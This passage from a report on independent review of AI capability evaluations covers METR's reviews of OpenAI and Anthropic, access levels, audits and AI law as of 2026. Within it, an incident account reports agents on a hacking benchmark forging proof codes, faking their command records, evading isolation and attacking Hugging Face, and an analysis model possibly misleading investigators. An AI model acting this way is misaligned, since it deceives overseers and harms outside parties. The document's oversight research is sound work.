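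OpenAI wrote that it had clarified the criteria, but METR could not find a clear rule, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the registration procedure. METR therefore counted this recommendation as only partly addressed. Setting a threshold before seeing the results protects against moving it afterwards, but outsiders can't tell that the developer set it in advance unless someone else holds a copy.

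This disagreement probably explains why the two totals for adopted recommendations differ. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of its 17 recommendations as adopted, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The totals would match if OpenAI treated the request for clear criteria as done.

The model card doesn't count METR's recommendations separately. It gives a total of 22 from all the reviewers, who also included SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers called urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because subtracting those leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests that the reviewers had ranked differently. A numbered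 list of the recommendations, naming the reviewers who made each one, would have prevented the confusion.

OpenAI explained why it rejected the three other urgent recommendations but did not say who had made them. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considered all of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to give the model several attempts in every test and use the best one. OpenAI answered that it had done this in some places and expected little gain from repeating all the tests this way. OpenAI may be right, but it did not run those tests, and testing that doesn't bring out a model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is.

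Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA in the threshold decision, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said the test measured something its other tests missed, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. This is a reasonable defense of the test, but ProtocolQA was the test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts, so removing it could have made a "High" classification more likely. Readers can't tell how much more likely without the criteria that OpenAI kept private.

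The remaining proposal was to compare open and closed models after accounting for refusals. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about how they handled malicious requests. This rejection is the easiest to accept because it rests on tests OpenAI had already run.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in computer security. METR's review can't confirm that conclusion, because METR examined the plan and the published paper but did not rerun the tests. SecureBio ran its own tests and found that a modified gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, but was less reliable than o3. SecureBio had also supplied the virology questions used in OpenAI's evaluations,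 so it was commenting on tests that included its own work. US fisheries guidelines would not allow this.

METR published its account in October 2025, 11 weeks after the release. A nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval first. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked it to remove a passage comparing the threshold criteria in the draft and published papers. As a result, the public cannot fully compare the two versions on the point where METR and OpenAI disagreed most.

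### Criteria that reviewers can check

A published list of what a developer should report would have shortened some of these arguments. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed such a list for chemical and biological evaluations, a reporting standard called STREAM. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is meant to help developers write clearer reports and to help outsiders see whether a report contains enough detail to judge the tests.

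STREAM calls for information under six headings: the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A reviewer can check a model card against these headings and note what is missing. Here is part of such a check on the gpt-oss card.

OpenAI reports that ProtocolQA has 108 questions and that TroubleshootingBench has 52 procedures with three questions each. For the virology test, the main text gives 350 questions, while an appendix gives 322 and calls that the final number. The difference may therefore be innocent, but readers should know which set produced the scores.

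The human baseline for ProtocolQA came from 19 scientists with doctorates, and the one for TroubleshootingBench came from 12. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of the 12 experts' scores, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, that figure depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so one more strong or weak expert could move it noticeably. Outsiders can see this only because OpenAI reported the number of experts.

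STREAM asks developers to explain how their results led to their conclusion and what results would have led to a different one. OpenAI gives thresholds for some individual tests but no rule for combining them, a gap that METR also found.

Stated criteria make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward detail, and they let different reviewers compare reports. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by perfectly describing a poor test. Florida's hurricane standards go further because they also set requirements for the model itself and lead to a vote, while STREAM does neither.

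### METR's early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has mostly reviewed arguments in its work with Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, meaning the risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk as very low but not negligible. METR reviewed whether the evidence supported that claim, which makes this a holistic review in the Forum's terms.

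According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material, and revised the report several times during the exchange. METR accepted the report's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. It also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that set out to game the review. Bowman and colleagues published METR's review together with one by Anthropic staff.

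The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, left a better record of its effects. Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). After METR reviewed the February 11 version, Anthropic sent a revised one on March 3. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences. Outsiders can therefore see where METR's opinion changed and why, which was impossible for the gpt-oss paper.

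Anthropic's February risk report contained a section on the danger that its models would automate AI research. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR again published an original and an updated review. METR's finding didn't mean that the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. Similarly, a fisheries panel can reject a model without knowing whether the stock is in trouble.

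### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. In the report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different amounts of evidence for each.

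*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned how Anthropic had reached that answer, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Because the review relied on Anthropic's own document, METR's agreement is weak evidence about anything the document leaves out.

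METR saw much more for the section on automated research, and it disagreed with Anthropic on a specific point. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

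The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company considered it plausible that the factor had already passed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

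Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the true factor is at least two is then about 44 percent. A fisheries council that accepted a 40 percent risk of overfishing would want a larger margin. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower the 44 percent figure, but readers told only that the factor is below two would not learn of the risk.

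METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The review came out on November 5, just over 16 weeks after the end of the period it covered. That delay makes the warning threshold less useful, because by then Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

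### The assessment of AI research acceleration

METR published the review alongside a much larger work, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the assessment, METR mainly examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. The assessment was partly a new analysis, since METR used Anthropic's data to make its own estimates.

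The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with four days plus preparation for each of the four members of the scallop panel. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI and test scores, including those of three recent models that Anthropic had not released.

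The central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the numerical evidence came from an index that combines scores on many AI benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. As in fish stock assessments, the interval from one model understated the uncertainty, particularly at the low end.

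When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models less closely to AI benchmarks than its competitors do. METR's access to the company's records helps here, but Anthropic still produced the scores. The consultant who reran New England's fish assessments in 1998 was in a similar position, because he could check the calculations more easily than the data behind them.

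METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If progress has doubled and four-fifths of the increase comes from AI, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. As with OpenAI's "High" level, whether Anthropic has met its threshold depends on the exact definition as well as the measurement. An analyst who counts all the acceleration would say that the company has reached a factor of two, while one who counts only AI's contribution might not. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

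Staff opinion was a poor guide to the pace of model improvement. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Some individual tasks may well have gone that much faster, but the models were improving only about twice as fast.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

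Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood relative to its safety policy.

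The safety argument for secrecy is stronger here than for a hurricane model, because a competitor that copies a hurricane model does not increase the danger from hurricanes. But the same redaction can also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell how much of the evidence was hidden for each reason. McCandlish's agreement with METR is reassuring about errors that would have embarrassed Anthropic, because he had good reason to point them out, but it does not replace an opinion from someone who has seen the evidence and has no stake in the outcome.

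### Compared with a fisheries panel

A US fisheries review panel usually has less time than METR had at Anthropic, but neither the analysts nor the reviewers can change the rules of the review on their own.

| | US fisheries panel | gpt-oss review, 2025 | Anthropic acceleration assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Usually the agency and the council, before anyone picks reviewers | OpenAI | Anthropic invited METR to study the subject |
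| Who picks the reviewers | Often the Center for Independent Experts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| New runs | The panel can ask the analysts for them | OpenAI ran extra tests after the review | METR analyzed internal data itself |
| Verdict | An answer on each term of reference | Recommendations, with no verdict on the release | Estimates, with ranges |
| Publication | Public report | After OpenAI's approval | After Anthropic's redactions |

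The biggest gap is in the choice of reviewers. Refusing payment protects METR's independence better than honoraria like those paid to the Center's experts would, but METR still needs developers to give it access. A reviewer that has assessed one company's reports five times in about a year also learns to see them the way the company does. Fisheries guidelines call for rotating reviewers for this reason. But few organizations can do METR's work now, so a commissioner might do better to add one new reviewer to each review than to replace METR.

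The comparison with fish stock reviews is less one-sided for new runs. OpenAI corrected a test and ran every model on it again, which is more than the scallop panel got from its analysts during the meeting. METR could also work directly with Anthropic's data for weeks. However, the AI reviewers had no right to any of this, which is a matter of access and law.

A fisheries panel's conclusions go to a Scientific and Statistical Committee, which must publish its reasons if it disagrees. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, but in the public model card it explained only why it rejected the three urgent ones, so outsiders can't judge the other rejections.

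Publication depends on the terms the reviewer negotiates. METR's right to announce redactions at Anthropic was useful because readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgment, but Anthropic still decided what to remove. An AI developer and its reviewer could adapt Florida's sealed envelope by naming a third party, before the work starts, to read the redacted evidence and report whether it supports the published conclusion.

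## Access to proprietary AI models and the power to demand it

A third party who reads redacted evidence can judge only what the developer showed the reviewer. Whoever commissions a review of a capability evaluation therefore has to decide beforehand what the reviewer will see and have a way to obtain it. Florida's hurricane commission has legal backing when it requests access, but most AI reviewers have had only the developer's agreement.

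### What a reviewer can miss

The invented developer will add safeguards once its model can break into 20 of 40 practice networks, and its first team counted 13. A reviewer who sees only that count can check almost nothing. Each further kind of material lets the reviewer find a different error.

| Material | What the reviewer could miss without it |
|---|---|
| The model | Abilities that the developer never tested, or a difference between the tested model and the released one |
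| A version without safeguards | Refusals that the developer counted as failures |
| Test items | Tasks that are impossible, too easy or wrongly scored |
| Transcripts | Cheating, broken tools and attempts that ended too early |
| Elicitation details | A weak prompt, poor tools or too few attempts |
| Internal results | Higher-scoring runs that the developer left out |

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block certain inputs and outputs. If these safeguards stopped the model at nine of the 40 networks, and it could have broken into seven of those, it would have scored 20 without them. To find this out, the reviewer needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training to refuse, and a way to switch off the classifiers.

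Faulty test items can be common. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets in ExploitGym, an AI benchmark of hacking tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If 12 of the 40 practice networks had the same fault, the developer's threshold would in effect be 20 of the 28 networks without it, or 71 percent instead of 50 percent.

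The same investigation shows why reviewers need transcripts as well as scores. AI agents working on ExploitGym worked out how to generate the codes meant to prove a break-in without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring would apparently have accepted these codes, and only the transcripts would have revealed the cheating. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had faked the record of some of its own commands. All the cases METR found were small experiments.

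More access of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. A reviewer who can only send prompts will probably not find it, even with the full training data.

### Model access, information and time

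Charnock and colleagues describe three dimensions of access, the first of which is access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal values and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change everything inside the model.

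One benefit of grey-box access is precision. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question with a probability of 0.3. A black-box evaluator has to estimate this by asking the question $n$ times, which leaves a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

Estimating the probability from ten tries gives a standard error of 0.14, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,100 tries. A grey-box evaluator can read the probability directly from the model. Reading probabilities helps much less with the practice networks, because breaking into one takes many steps and no single probability gives the chance of success. The greater benefit of access for those tests is being able to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

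The second dimension is information about the model's training data, deployment, internal evaluations and safeguards. For internal evaluations, a developer might only assert that its results agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. It might instead describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

The third dimension is time. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. Charnock and colleagues interpret the EU's code of practice for AI developers to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. But the longer an evaluation takes, the more likely it is that the developer will change the model before releasing it, and the evaluator will then have tested the wrong version.

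From these dimensions, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and raw reasoning | Adds further training, answer probabilities and classifier responses | White-box |
| Internal evaluations | The developer's assertions | A detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
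| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 is enough for an outsider to run new tests, but not for a methodology review, because the reviewer gets no description of how the developer ran its own tests. A methodology reviewer would do best with AL3 information and could manage with AL1 model access. Charnock and colleagues say developers need not choose the same level in every dimension, so the scheme allows this combination.

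The levels are less consistent about time. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but they give it 20 business days, which they elsewhere describe as long enough for both. They based the levels on public information, so developers may already be giving some evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

### How much confidence an audit can give

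Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how far readers can rely on the result. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a developer's safety and security practices. The higher levels cover the whole company, because an audit of one well-behaved model could give a false impression of a company that also runs riskier models internally.

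| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
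| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the invented developer ran both tests, with 13 and 24 break-ins, and reported only the first result. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the company's account. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the internal tests and check the records behind the release decision, and could well discover the unreported result.

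Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and access to internal data, but covered only one subject.

The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain. Its claims about what each level can detect rest on expert judgment, which nobody has tested by planting errors for auditors to find. Some of its authors also work for organizations that assess AI developers and could benefit from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it makes auditors state what their audit could have missed.

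A contract should list the items a reviewer will get, because papers define access labels differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind a model's answer probabilities, in the mostly black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box access.

### Developers' reasons for refusing, and the proposed answers

Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Researchers have used answer probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. The usual safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's own servers and let evaluators use it through a controlled interface, with temporary accounts and logged activity. OpenAI has let outsiders further train models and see answer probabilities this way. When evaluators need internal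 records, they can work at the developer's offices, as METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a proprietary model.

A leak could also help criminals, who could use a helpful-only model or a list of classifier weaknesses in an attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest having different auditors examine different parts of the company so that nobody holds all of its secrets. They also cite company mergers, in which "clean teams" study confidential records but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given government testers in Britain and the United States details of their classifiers, including known weaknesses. This is good evidence that sharing is possible, though a developer may trust a government institute more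 than a small nonprofit.

Hazardous content is harder to deal with, because the transcript of a biology test may contain instructions that nobody should publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that are not central to the result, or restricting the transcripts to evaluators with strong security. The second option is better for the review, because if the developer blacks out a laboratory procedure, the reviewer can't check whether the scorer was right to mark it as correct.

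Reviews also take up staff time, often just before a release. A developer can appoint one person to deal with the reviewers, and standard contract terms would save negotiating each review from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, that could be a starting point.

Privacy-preserving tests could avoid much of the conflict. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip. The chip runs them together and releases only the output both sides have agreed on, so neither sees the other's material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. And if the agreed output is only a score, reviewers can't read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated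 or a tool broke.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. They were examining an incident, but they faced much the same access problems as reviewers of a capability score.

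METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior, and set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13, but those events were out of scope. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behavior had arisen in training.

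The original plan was for two days on site, ending on July 31. The investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search probably left out many agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, the company invited the team back for two days in early August. METR noted in its second report that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team for another two days in mid-August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Some of these were already in the first set.

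METR then tested how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any reviewer can use this check when the developer supplies two records of the same events, although it can't reveal anything missing from both.

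OpenAI was generous in some respects. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI let it process up to ten times as much text per minute on the last visit as on the first. But METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

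The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analyzing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A commissioner should therefore ask for enough time and staff to check such an analysis, and for permission to use a model from another developer.

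OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms in general. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so.

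### When the developer chooses the reviewer

METR needs developers' cooperation. It acknowledged in a footnote that it knew its OpenAI report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions.

A developer can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, setting the scope and approving publication, and readers can see some of these influences more easily than others. They can see that the scope is narrow if the reviewer may publish the review questions. The choice of reviewer is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know who else the developer considered or why it rejected them.

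A developer's power to approve publication can do the most damage, because it can distort the whole public record. Suppose outsiders review ten evaluations and find serious faults in four, and the developers block three of those four reviews. The public sees seven reviews, one of them critical, and concludes that about 14 percent of evaluations have serious faults, when the true figure is 40 percent. This can happen even if every published review is honest and complete. Anthropic had the power to block one of METR's reviews in 2026 and did not use it, but if it had, the public might not have found out.

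Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors at set points and put its objections on record, but the auditor would decide the conclusions. They would also let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do. In our example, an auditor who could not see the transcripts would report that the evidence did not support the count of 13.

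Independent funding is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. To stay below 15 percent, an auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees. The EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that its rules for the most advanced models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so the auditor would have to serve at least nearly half of them unless it also did other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI and call for urgent research on ways to pay auditors other than through the companies they audit. An independent body could also assign the reviewers, as the Center for Independent Experts does for fisheries, but it could not force a developer to give them access.

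### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Outside review | Access | Effect of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | The company takes it into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Not required | No right of access for reviewers | None specified |
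| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not required | No right of access for reviewers | None specified |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Annual audit of whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | Publication, and a possible fine if the company broke its framework |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | Early access for the government | None formally |

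The EU's code comes closest to requiring the kind of review that fisheries use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes it as a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that a company that signs must use outside evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

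The code mainly provides for new tests. Charnock and colleagues read it as also giving evaluators the test sets and past results where appropriate, which would let them review the developer's methods, but they acknowledge that others may read it differently. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, must add safeguards and assess the model again. The AI Act is stronger. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Using that power takes skilled staff, and when the Commission published the code, the drafters warned that its AI Office had too few.

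The US government has asked for access to models without legally requiring it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Developers therefore have reason to cooperate with the voluntary framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so outsiders can't tell whether the government examines developers' test methods.

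California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer can comply by describing its use of outside assessors, however limited. California also protects employees who report dangers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue over retaliation. An employee may be the only person able to reveal that a developer left out the test with 24 break-ins.

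Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the annual audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for developers of the largest models if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, along with other materials it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The law does not mention running the model.

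The audit checks compliance, so its value depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose the invented developer's framework says only that it will test the model on 40 practice networks and add safeguards at 20 break-ins. The team that used a plain prompt and a single attempt did that, and the auditor could report full compliance. If the framework had promised the best available tools and several attempts, the auditor would have to report a deviation. A vague framework is easier to comply with, although the law does require developers to explain how they assess their thresholds and take account of industry best practice.

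The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, so Illinois has no equivalent of Florida's closed session, where officials see the secret material before they vote.

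A critical report does not by itself stop a release or lead to a fine, but the attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, and the report could be useful evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties. For the smallest developer the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost.

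## Reviewing AI evaluations without shared data

Even an AI auditor with every legal power would lack some things that fisheries reviewers have. A panel reviewing Gray Bank sole has 30 years of survey results, agrees with the analysts that they are estimating how many tonnes of sole there are, and can expect later surveys to expose a bad estimate. Reviewers of AI evaluations rarely have any of these advantages, and the developer may not let them see the test items either.

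### What fisheries reviewers share

AI tests rarely stay useful long enough to produce a series of comparable scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually master a benchmark soon after it appears, and someone then writes a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent in less than a year. If each test is useful for only a year or two, there is little data for a retrospective analysis, the source of Mohn's rho.

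AI reviewers have an advantage here because an evaluator can run an old model on a new test. METR has done this with models going back to 2019, but it works only while the developer keeps the old model available.

Agreeing on what to measure is harder. Biomass is difficult to estimate, but it has an agreed unit, the tonne. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement. If one model breaks into 13 practice networks and its successor breaks into 24, the extra 11 could all share one easy flaw, or they could include the first well-defended ones. Lewis accepts that a higher score is still evidence that a model is better, but it isn't evidence of how much better.

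In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the idea but raised two objections. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Scores also depend on the text used and on how each model splits it into pieces, which makes it hard to compare companies. Even if developers agreed on this number, it could miss much of what capability thresholds are meant to cover.

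The error in the 2008 cod assessment was discovered because later surveys checked repeatedly for the same fish. The AI equivalent is to retest the same model with better elicitation. But a developer has little reason to retest a model it has already replaced, so an underestimate of its capabilities may never be discovered.

### Why test items stay private

If test items are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower effect, in which developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular AI benchmark, so their models gradually become suited to that particular test.

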